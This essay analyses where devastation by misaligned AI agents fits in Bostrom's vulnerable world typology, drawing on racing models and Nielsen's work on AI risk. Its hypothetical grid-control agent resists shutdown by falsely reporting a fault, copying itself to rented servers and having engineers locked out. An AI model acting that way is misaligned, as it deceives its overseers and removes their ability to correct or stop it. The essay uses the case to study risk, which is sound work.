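# Misaligned AI agents and the categories of the vulnerable world hypothesis

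## The four types of vulnerability and the AI agent in question

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently strengthens its weak policing and global governance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this claim and sorted the dangers into four types, according to who would do the damage and why. In his standard examples, the people are easy to tell apart from the invention because somebody sets off the bomb, burns the fuel or runs the experiment. The distinction is less clear for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would be an invention that may also act, so people who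 accept the typology can disagree about where it belongs.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful technology policy. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it. He uses "technology" broadly enough to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines, so an AI system counts as a ball.

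Bostrom acknowledges that the urn is a loose metaphor, since some inventions lead to others and many people are drawing at once. In an online reader discussion of the working paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, one commenter proposed that some white balls also lighten the colour of the balls still in the urn, as a century of medical progress has lowered the risk of a human-caused pandemic. If so, continued drawing would not inevitably lead to disaster.

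Loosely put, the hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. The precise version ties the danger to a social setting that Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake. Third, the population of actors, both individuals and states, is large and has what he calls a "wide and recognizably human distribution of motives". Many of them want money, power, status or comfort, but a few,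 whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Civilizational devastation is also defined by a threshold of harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over ten years. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, but he sets the threshold lower because a catastrophe well short of extinction could justify drastic remedies. A misaligned AI system could therefore meet the threshold without killing everyone.

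Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization could avoid catastrophe through stabilization, which means leaving the semi-anarchic default condition in a way that keeps a vulnerability from causing one. He identifies two general means of stabilization, extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong global governance between them. How much each one helps depends on the type of vulnerability.

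### The four types

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The standard example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. The secret would have leaked or other scientists would have rediscovered it, and before long any inventive science student could have destroyed a city.

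The difficulty of making nuclear weapons was less obvious in advance than it now seems. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculated that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost on the order of $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, if it could be converted efficiently. Nuclear weapons are expensive chiefly because of the material they require.

In the easy-nukes world, hundreds of people who each destroy one city are enough to devastate civilization, even if they do not coordinate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a part of the residual that no threat of punishment would deter, which would be more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of taking some action, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p*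 is one in a million, that chance is about 63 per cent for a million people and more than 99 per cent for five million.

The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, that might not qualify, since most cities would probably survive. It would qualify if they could spend that year making a pathogen that can kill billions in one release, because one success by one group would be enough.

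In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, face incentives to do so. The destruction need not be easy to cause. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike." By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning that either could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, in large part because missile submarines were so hard to find. Bostrom imagines instead that submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider radius, and launches are very hard to detect. The side that fired first would then survive relatively unscathed, or believe it would, and the other would be destroyed. Each government would have reason to fear that the other might strike first out of fear, and a crisis could easily end in all-out war.

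The harm in a Type-2a case can also be a risk. An actor may have an incentive to gamble for its own benefit when everyone would bear the losses if the gamble failed. Economists would call this a risk externality, and it means that many accidents that might look like bad luck belong under Type-2a.

Type-2b covers damage that no single actor could do. A great many actors each have an incentive, again in the semi-anarchic default condition, to take some slightly damaging action, and the combined effect is devastation. In the "worse global warming" example, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so the world warms by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three. Almost everybody drives, though one person's driving makes no noticeable difference. Bostrom thinks that if an action would devastate civilization when half the world took it, saving each person less than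 1 per cent of a year's income may be enough to tempt that half.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that, by default, leads to inadvertent devastation when the technology is discovered. In the "surprising strangelets" example, a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and judged its chance completely negligible, but such an analysis can contain mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatonnes, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but the other also contributed, and the actual yield was 15 megatonnes.

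Bostrom uses "inadvertent" in a narrow sense. The disaster must be unwanted, and it must also come from bad luck rather than failed coordination. The test is what the key actors would have done if they had been adequately coordinated. If they would still have gone ahead, in the mistaken belief that the benefits outweighed the harms, the case is Type-0. If they would have preferred to wait but went ahead because a rival might not, it is Type-2a.

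He applies this to the Manhattan Project. Suppose its scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would presumably have wanted to take those years, but they would also have worried that Hitler might not wait, and might have decided to test the bomb anyway. If the atmosphere had then ignited, nobody would have intended the destruction, but the strategic situation would have pushed them into taking the risk.

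### What separates the types

The types differ in how many actors can do the damage, how unusual a motive those actors need, and whether anyone intends the damage or knowingly risks it.

| Type | Who can do the damage | Motive | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1, easy nukes | Very many individuals or small groups | Very unusual: destruction even at high cost to oneself | Someone means to destroy |
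| Type-2a, safe first strike | A few powerful actors, typically states | Ordinary: security, advantage, fear of a rival | Someone means to destroy, or knowingly runs the risk |
| Type-2b, worse global warming | A great many actors together, none alone | Ordinary: money, status, convenience | Nobody aims at devastation, though many may know that they add to it |
| Type-0, surprising strangelets | Whoever puts the new technology to use | Ordinary and responsible | Nobody intends it, and the users misjudge the risk |

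The danger depends on the first two columns together. If only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, a handful of such actors would be little cause for alarm. The same proportion among billions of people with bombs would be fatal. So a rare motive is dangerous only where the capability is widespread, and where few actors have the capability, the danger has to come from incentives that would move almost anyone in their position. Bostrom adds in a note that Type-0 can be seen as the limiting case of Type-1, in which the number of ill-intentioned people needed for devastation has fallen to zero.

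Bostrom uses the word "actor" throughout this scheme without defining it. The word plainly includes states, so an actor need not be an individual human. But his definitions of Types 1, 2a and 2b all refer to the semi-anarchic default condition, which includes a population with recognizably human motives. Those motives matter to all three types, because Type 1 relies on the small fraction of any human population that would choose destruction, and both forms of Type 2 rely on incentives that appeal widely to people or to the states they run.

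The definition of Type-0 omits the condition and requires only a technology, a hidden risk and a default outcome. Human beings appear in the accompanying explanation, as normally responsible people who go ahead after an ordinary amount of scrutiny. When a machine is the immediate source of the damage, we can therefore ask whether the disaster is Type-0 without first deciding whether the machine is an actor. We would have to decide that before placing the machine itself in the apocalyptic residual or among the powerful actors of Type-2a.

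Nielsen notices the human assumption, but only in a parenthesis, where he remarks that categories such as "governance" or "diverse motivations" might have very different and perhaps unclear meanings for lifeforms very different from humans. He then accepts the definition. His remark is about lifeforms in general, and applying it to AI agents is a fairly natural extension of his point.

### Where AI appears in the paper

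The paper mentions AI in only a few places, several of them in the notes. Bostrom mentions it most directly in discussing Type-2a, where he lists AI among the fields that might produce a real counterpart to the safe first strike, along with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and vast swarms of killer drones. States would hold the new capability and be tempted to use it. In a related note, he counts AI among the advances that threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals.

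Bostrom also gives AI a part in the remedy. To show what very intensive preventive policing might look like, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Algorithms classify what each wearer is doing and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can send a police unit or a drone. Human overseers and other AI mechanisms monitor the officers. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He suggests elsewhere that machine learning could help make such surveillance harder to abuse.

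In a note, Bostrom imagines rulers who would kill a large part of their own population to keep power or gain resources. At present this would usually backfire, because it would spark revolts and wreck the economy. A centralized AI police force that reliably suppressed resistance, together with robots that replaced human workers, could weaken both deterrents. He classifies this scenario as Type-2a because the rulers are the powerful actors with an incentive to kill. He also classifies a race to develop machine superintelligence as Type-2a, because competition might lead a developer to launch its AI before it is safe.

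In these passages, the AI serves as a weapon, a sensor, or a means for a ruler to hold on to power. It never does the damage for its own ends. The superintelligence race comes closest to a case of a misaligned agent, but there Bostrom describes the developer's dilemma, not what the unsafe AI would go on to do. In one long note, he allows for non-human minds with preferences, mentioning "superintelligent constituencies" that might be impatient for humanity to reach some advancement. He doesn't say that these are AI systems, and they don't devastate anything.

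The gap is a little surprising, since Bostrom is so well known for his work on the risks of superintelligence. Nielsen thinks this reputation tempts readers to approach the hypothesis mainly through AI, which he considers a mistake because the hypothesis is broader and deserves study on its own merits first. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a discussion of the working paper, one commenter gave superintelligent AI as an example of a threat so great that even distant space colonies would offer no protection, but nobody said which of the four types it was.

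### The agent at issue

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to keep a region's electricity supply stable at low cost, and gives it control over switching, contracts and maintenance crews. During training, the agent scores well whenever a stability index stays high. It learns the goal of keeping the index high, and for a long time nobody can distinguish this goal from the one the company intended. Then demand surges one summer, and the surest way to keep the index high is to cut off whole districts and leave them without power. The engineers decide to shut the agent down. A shutdown would end its control over the index, so the agent reports a false fault in the shutdown system, copies itself to rented servers, and pays contractors to change the locks on the control room.

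A blackout in one region would fall far short of civilizational devastation, but an agent with the same goal and control over most of the world's grids might cause it. The agent would not need to hate people or want ruin. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different goals would give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and its own continued operation. An odd but harmless-sounding goal can therefore set the agent against the people who want to switch it off.

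The same grid can fail in two other ways that are easier to classify under the typology. In one, a saboteur steals a password and orders the agent to black out a city, and the agent obeys. This is misuse, because the saboteur intends the damage and the agent stops when the engineers cancel his access and countermand the order. If the means of such sabotage were common and destructive enough, the vulnerability would be Type-1. If only a few governments had them and faced strong incentives to use them, it would be Type-2a.

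In the other case, a sensor gives a wrong reading, the software trips a power line, and the blackout spreads. This is an ordinary malfunction, because the blackout serves no person's or machine's goal and nothing stops engineers from replacing the sensor. A fault like this could be Type-0 if it happened on a large enough scale, was well hidden, and was in software that coordinated operators would have installed anyway.

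The misaligned agent differs from the obedient one because the damage serves a goal no human gave it. It differs from the faulty one because it looks for another route to a high index when the engineers block the first. Bostrom does not separate the three cases, and the borders between them are not perfectly sharp. A saboteur might build an agent with a destructive goal and then lose control of it, in which case the damage is no longer simply misuse. The company could also fairly attribute its whole disaster to a defect in training. Whether resourceful resistance to correction is enough to make the grid agent an actor rather than a device depends on a theory of agency, which the typology does not include.

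Devastation by a misaligned AI agent might fit one of the four types as they stand, fit only if one of them is widened, or need a type of its own. Few people have discussed the question in these terms, and the possible answers mostly apply general views about AI risk. One answer is that the existing types already cover the risk, because human developers decide to build and release such systems, and their incentives or honest mistakes determine the type. A second is that AI's destructive power is what matters for the typology, and that it makes little difference whether a person or the AI itself directs that power. A third treats the AI agent as one more actor, so the existing types still hold once machines are counted among the actors. The fourth is that an invention that pursues its own goal and does the damage itself fits none of the four definitions, so the typology needs a new type.

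## The view that human developers' choices already place the risk

On this view, a misaligned AI is a technology like any other, only more dangerous, and its place in the typology depends on what the people who build or release it believed about the danger and why they went ahead. Bostrom comes close to this position in a note about a race to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He does not extend the point to misaligned AI in general, so the fuller case applies his definitions to examples he did not discuss.

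### Inventions that act

Proof that an AI agent acts would not be proof that it is no longer a technology, because Bostrom uses the word for all "instrumentally efficacious templates and procedures", which is roughly any method of getting something done. Many of these, such as ideologies and institutional designs, work only through the people who believe in them or carry them out. Once people staff an institution, it may well act. States are products of institutional design and also the standard powerful actors of Type-2a, so the same thing can be both an invention and an actor.

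In Bostrom's "runaway mob" example, the danger consists entirely of actors. He imagines a mob that kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, and so grows larger and more formidable. An invention could change conditions so that such mobs form more easily or are harder to break up. He suggests that a clever "cryptoeconomic" mechanism, a set of rules and digital payments that rewards people for taking part, might make criminal enterprises much easier to expand. The mechanism would be the black ball, though people would do the killing. Bostrom puts the case under Type-2b, where a great many actors each have an incentive to add a little to the damage, and he adds no separate type for inventions used to recruit people.

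The example supports the view less than it first seems to. The mob is a Type-2b case because each person in it has an excellent reason to join. The inventor of the payment mechanism plays no part in the classification. If an AI agent is like the mob, then the agent's own incentives matter, which is the view that the agent is one more actor. The mob's members are also human beings with an ordinary fear of death, so the semi-anarchic default condition already covers them. The example does show that an invention can do damage through actors and still belong to an existing type. The argument for looking at developers rests on a different passage, about accidents.

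### Castle Bravissimo

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, realized that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in Earth's history and might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations. They indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this. The scientists who wrote the report Oppenheimer commissioned thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they called their argument complex, admitted that it lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and recommended more work.

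In a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo", Bostrom asks what would have happened if the atmosphere had been ignitable and the physicists had missed this as easily as they later missed the contribution of lithium-7 at Castle Bravo. He thinks the scenario fits Type-0 only ambiguously, even though it looks like a pure accident, because rivalry with Germany might have led the scientists to test the bomb even if they had known of the risk.

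Two historical details complicate the excuse of rivalry. According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and Bostrom notes that this may have further dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb. Germany may have been less reckless than the Americans supposed. Many of the scientists who had justified their work by the danger of a Nazi bomb also carried on after Germany's defeat. Fear of a rival can lead people to take risks even when the rival is barely competing, and a project begun out of that fear can continue after the fear has passed.

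This passage's note on superintelligence gives a possible real-world version of the same Type-2a case. Bostrom describes a leading developer who must either launch its own AI before it is safe or lose its lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. His reasoning does not depend on what the unsafe AI would do afterwards. The developer would face the same dilemma whether the AI might take over power grids or ignite the atmosphere.

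### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which the note cites, models such a race mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as hoped with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

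Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, all the teams pick the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose total safety instead.

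With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The chance rises to 80 per cent with five such rivals, and falls to zero with two that are half as hostile. Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of information more surprising. The teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. For two bitter rivals and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, one in three if each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

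In this model a team can always make its AI completely safe, and it gives up only its lead by doing so. If the teams merged or made a binding agreement, they would all prefer *s* = 1 and there would be no disaster. Every disaster in the model is therefore a failure of coordination, which fits Type-2a perfectly. But the fit depends on assuming that precautions can remove the whole risk and that each team knows how much risk it is running. A real developer might take extensive precautions that do not work. The AI appears in the model only as a random draw that comes out well or badly, so one can analyse the race without treating the AI as an actor, but the model cannot be used to analyse disasters that happen without a race.

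### The coordination test with numbers

Type-0 and Type-2a differ in whether the key actors would still have gone ahead if they had been adequately coordinated. Suppose a few companies are about to launch AI systems that, if misaligned, would kill 15 per cent of eight billion people, or 1.2 billion. The percentages in the table are invented, and disaster occurs in every row.

| Case | What the people involved know and want | Would a coordinated world have gone ahead? | Type |
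|---|---|---|---|
| The underestimate | They put the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent, and it is really 20 per cent | Yes, by mistake | Type-0 |
| The race | They put it at 10 per cent and would rather wait, but fear that a rival will not | No | Type-2a |
| The gamble | A single world project knows that it is 10 per cent and accepts it | Yes, knowingly | No clean fit |
| The deliberate release | Destructive agents are easy to obtain, and someone wants devastation | No | Type-1 |

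In the underestimate case, the developers think they are accepting an average of 1.2 million deaths, but the true figure is 240 million. A well-run world might accept the smaller number for a technology that promised to cure most diseases, in which case it would also have launched the system by mistake. In the race case, the developers know that the average is 120 million deaths. Each would sign an enforceable agreement to wait if the others did, but without such an agreement, one of them launches.

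If a person deliberately releases an agent and orders it to destroy cities, the agent is obeying him and is misaligned only from the developer's point of view. But somebody might release an agent whose goals he did not choose, knowing that nobody could control it, out of hatred or just to see what would happen. (Bostrom lists both among the motives of people who would set off easy nukes.) The agent would then be pursuing its own goals, but on the present view the case would still be Type-1, because a member of the apocalyptic residual released it. Releases would have to be easy enough for the residual to make devastation extremely likely, so one such person with rare access to a laboratory would not be enough.

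Type-2b can also include misaligned AI. Thousands of firms might each hand a little more control to AI agents because it saves money. Each firm's decision would matter little, but together they would give misaligned agents the means to devastate civilization. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organization Apollo Research, expect that even if people are careful at first, the prospect of economic gain will lead them to give AI systems wider permissions and more sensitive work over time. Their account of how humans could create the conditions for losing control also matches the table. People might make wrong assumptions about a system, accept greater risk to get more use out of it, or give in to pressure to keep up with competitors.

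*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is a precedent for sorting AI disasters entirely by human circumstances. It uses a decision tree about developers to classify the ways in which people might deploy a misaligned AI too powerful for humanity to survive. The tree branches first on whether any single team was primarily responsible, then on whether the team failed to recognize the system's power or its misalignment, and finally on whether the team deployed the system voluntarily. The tree is meant to be exhaustive, which supports the view that every such disaster can be classified by human choices. However, the stated reason for the design is that the work addresses AI developers, so the tree may suit them without being the best description of what goes wrong.

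Under the vulnerable world hypothesis devastation has to be extremely likely, and under Type-0 it has to be the default outcome. A single launch with the invented 20 per cent chance of disaster meets neither standard, though Bostrom seems to relax the requirement when he counts a 1 per cent risk of igniting the atmosphere as a Type-2a harm. The risk grows if developers keep launching. If the launches are independent, ten at 20 per cent each would bring the chance of at least one disaster to 89 per cent, and 22 at 10 per cent each would bring it to about 90 per cent. Stix and colleagues similarly call every deployment "a roll of the dice" once an AI system has the means to escape control. Assuming independence probably overstates the combined risk, though, because nine safe launches would be some evidence that the tenth will be safe too.

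### The knowing gamble

The gamble is the hardest case in the table to classify. It satisfies part of the Type-0 definition, since the disaster came from bad luck and not from a coordination failure. But the risk was known, and Type-0 requires a hidden one. Bostrom also requires that the actors were wrong to think the benefits would outweigh the costs, and that the costs turned out larger than expected. This condition could be stretched to fit the gamble, since any lost bet turns out worse than the average outcome of betting. But his examples depend on miscalculation, and someone who loses a bet at known odds may not have miscalculated.

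Type-2a fits no better, because its definition concerns incentives in the semi-anarchic default condition, and a fully coordinated world has left that condition. The gamble may not even fall under the hypothesis, which is about devastation that becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the default condition. In this case, the world takes the risk after leaving it.

The same problem arises without AI. A new kind of reactor that promises limitless energy but has a known 10 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere would be just as hard to place. Bostrom acknowledges the underlying trade-off in a note to the Type-0 definition, where he mentions the economist Charles Jones's model of how a rational planner would balance growth against the risk that some innovations shorten lives. He does not assign the case in which that planner is unlucky to any type. A defender of the human-choices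 view can accept this. If the typology needs a repair here, it needs a place for informed gambles, which would include reactors and pathogens as well as AI.

It also matters who takes part in the decision. Suppose the "world project" is really three companies and two governments that coordinate well with one another but consult nobody else. They would still impose a risk on billions of other people, much as in Type-2a. A mild form of this problem affects even the surprising strangelets. Bostrom concedes in a note that the people who fund particle accelerators may care more about satisfying curiosity, and less about risk, than the public that pays for them. Competition for prestige between nations may also increase the spending.

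Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They treat loss of control as a harm to both the developer and its rival, and allow that harm to outweigh the value of winning. If both states think the harm would be great enough, both pause. For other parameter values, both would prefer a joint pause but each is afraid of pausing alone, and a disaster in that situation would be a clear Type-2a case.

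If the states think the cost is low enough, each races whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues note that this region includes more than the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better if both held back. In the rest of the region, then, at least one state does not prefer a joint pause to a joint race, even with a guarantee that the other would stop. It is unclear what "adequately coordinated" actors would do there, and the answer might depend on whether one state could pay the other to wait.

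### Whether a much-discussed risk can be hidden

The underestimate counts as Type-0 only if the risk was hidden, and people have argued in public about misaligned AI for years. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51.4 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on the scale of a permanent loss of human control. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which makes it hard for them to claim later that the risk was hidden.

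But a risk can be "hidden" even if people have already heard of it. Physicists had analysed the strangelet scenario in print before Bostrom chose it as his cleaner example of Type-0, and he had himself co-written a paper on such accelerator disasters. A flaw in the analysis might be the hidden part. At Castle Bravo, everyone knew that the bomb would be powerful, but the scientists were wrong about how powerful. A developer could likewise have read every warning about misaligned AI and still be badly wrong about the size of the risk. That developer could also have signed the 2023 statement, since a person can think the general danger deserves priority and still believe that their own system is safe.

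The two cases differ somewhat, however, because published analysis put the strangelet risk at next to nothing, whereas informed people disagree openly about AI. A developer who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent has taken one side of a dispute. Bostrom describes the people in a Type-0 case as normally responsible and says they go ahead after an ordinary amount of scrutiny. A developer who considered the warnings fairly might meet that description, but one who dismissed them would be negligent, and would be unaware of the risk only because they had declined to look into it.

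Competition can also produce the mistake, because a company that badly wants to win has a motive to believe that its system is safe and less time to check. So we need to decide whether the coordination test holds developers' beliefs fixed. If the coordinated developers still believe the risk is 0.1 per cent, they go ahead and the case is Type-0. If coordination would have given them ten more years of study, they might have discovered that the risk was 20 per cent and stopped, which makes the disaster look more like Type-2a. Bostrom's definition suits the first reading, because his coordinated actors proceed on a mistaken belief, but his atmosphere example suits the second, because the scientists would have wanted time to learn more.

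Developers can also go wrong without any rivalry. Suppose ten well-meaning developers study a system separately, and each has a 10 per cent chance of underestimating the danger badly enough to launch. The chance that at least one launches is about 65 per cent, even if the other nine could easily have persuaded that developer to wait. Bostrom calls this pattern the unilateralist's curse, and applies it to decisions such as publishing the design of a nuclear weapon. The AI case is hard to classify. It is not Type-0, because coordination would have prevented the launch, but nobody knowingly ran a large risk to get ahead of a rival.

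An outside observer may find it very hard to tell whether a developer took a risk because it underestimated the danger or because it was racing a rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He plainly has competition in mind, but the remark doesn't show how likely he thinks a disaster is, so it could not settle which type a later accident belonged to. Rendall and colleagues also note that an American congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for general AI in 2024, while in their judgement China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the fear of a rival may once again be greater than the rival's actual efforts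 justify.

If developers underestimate the risk, more research into it could correct their estimate. Bostrom doubts that appeals for voluntary caution would be very effective in a race, because the risk-taker keeps a private benefit while everyone shares the danger.

### What the human decision explains

Two companies in the same race, with the same beliefs about the risk, could launch on the same day and cause different disasters. One company's software trips a power line because of a faulty sensor, and the failure spreads around the world. The other company's grid agent cuts off whole districts to keep its stability index high and copies itself to rented servers when the engineers try to shut it down. If human choices determine the type of vulnerability, both disasters are the same type.

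A defender would say that this is the right result. A pathogen also copies itself and adapts to countermeasures, and strange matter would convert everything it touched, yet neither has its own type. The typology covers how people come to release such things, and what happens afterward is a question for biologists, physicists or computer scientists. The racing model is a good example of how much one can learn about the danger without examining how the AI itself works.

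However, the companies' decisions explain only why the agent had control of the grid. Any explanation of why it reported a false fault in the shutdown system has to include the index it was trying to keep high. Stix and colleagues make a similar division using the example of a bomb, which needs explosives and wires in a suitable setting and then something to ignite it. They compare an AI system with enough capability and access to the prepared bomb, and misalignment or some other malfunction to what ignites it. Without such a malfunction, they think loss of control is implausible. In their scheme, human choices mostly account for the preparation, though they also allow that an AI system could exploit weaknesses to gain access that nobody meant it to have.

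The second route is harder to reconcile with the view, because no human decided to give the system its access. A defender can instead apply the coordination test to the decision to build the system, perhaps years earlier. If any well-coordinated world would have built it in the honest belief that it was safe, the disaster is Type-0, whatever the system later did on its own. A defender can always make this reply, since people build the first AI systems even if those systems go on to build others. But the same reply is available for every invention, and Bostrom does not always use it. He classified the runaway mob by the mob's incentives, though he could have classified it by the choices of whoever devised the payment mechanism.

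## The view that the power of AI matters more than its independence

In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) attributes the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) to the power it would confer, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines". If an AI system designs a pathogen that kills a billion people, the death toll is the same whether a terrorist or the system releases it. On this view, the developers' reasons for building a system and any goals of the system's own matter less than what the system makes possible.

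Nielsen finds a rogue superintelligence plausible and rejects the suggestion that he is merely worried about misuse. He argues that we can judge whether superintelligence threatens humanity, and decide what to do about it, without first settling whether it would escape control. He thinks the usual emphasis on rogue AI has led people who find that story far-fetched to dismiss the whole danger. He does not apply the argument to Bostrom's four types, so we have to infer what it means for the typology.

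### Recipes for ruin

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) asks the reader to set AI aside and imagine asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe that a bright teenager could follow, with $10,000 and a month's work, to build a device that destroys the world. He calls such a cheap, easy and immensely destructive method a "recipe for ruin". Whether one exists depends on physics and existing technology, so we can consider the question without guessing how capable AI will become.

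Nielsen uses fire as a counterexample to many people's firm belief that great destruction must take great effort. One person can start a fire for free, yet in 2014 Americans spent an estimated $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it. He also discusses ice-nine, a fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more ice-nine. A single crystal could freeze the oceans without any large source of energy.

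Nielsen is only partly reassured by the common argument that if ice-nine were possible, the random motion of water molecules would have produced it by now. Water molecules can form so many arrangements that random motion has produced only a tiny share of them in billions of years, but someone who understood water deeply could search for the dangerous ones deliberately. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they knew enough chemistry, they might be able to burn the whole surface with a little oxygen and an intense spark, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. He has not done the detailed calculations, but if he is right, the inhabitants are safe only because they don't know how to start the fire.

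The next question is whether a superintelligence could find such a recipe. It might be far cleverer than any human and still fall well short of the oracle. Nielsen thinks the need for experiments would limit it most where the answer depends on accidents of history. For example, nobody could work out from pure physics that human bodies use DNA. Where people already have an accurate theory, thinking alone might achieve much more, as it did in the discovery of public-key cryptography.

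This distinction somewhat weakens his main example in 2025, the engineered pathogen. How a virus spreads and kills depends on human immune systems, so an AI designing one would probably need laboratory results as well as theory. But it could build on existing data. Nielsen points out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, learned from widely available public data.

This kind of disaster can then be avoided only if at least one of four conditions holds: no recipe for ruin exists, AI is unable to find one, AI's safeguards keep people from learning any recipe it finds, or no human has both the wish and the ability to use it. Nielsen strongly doubts all four.

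Nielsen gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. Its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. The cult's attacks killed dozens, and according to one historian, police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill more than four million people. Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence such groups have mostly lacked. In Bostrom's terms, the apocalyptic residual already exists, and AI would make more of its members capable of mass destruction.

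### How alignment could hasten the danger

Nielsen argues that much of the work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, speeds up the arrival of dangerous technologies. One widely used alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training makes the better-rated kinds more likely. This method made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots such as Tay, which Microsoft released in 2016 and which soon learned racial slurs from its users. Nielsen thinks AI would have attracted much less attention and money if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay.

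He compares alignment to the trigger of a nuclear bomb. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so a reliable trigger makes them worth having. Similarly, customers and governments want AI that behaves predictably, and their spending funds more capable systems. ChatGPT's success is good evidence that alignment helps sell AI. It is much weaker evidence about how long dangerous capabilities would have taken to arrive without alignment, since companies might have found other ways to make their products acceptable.

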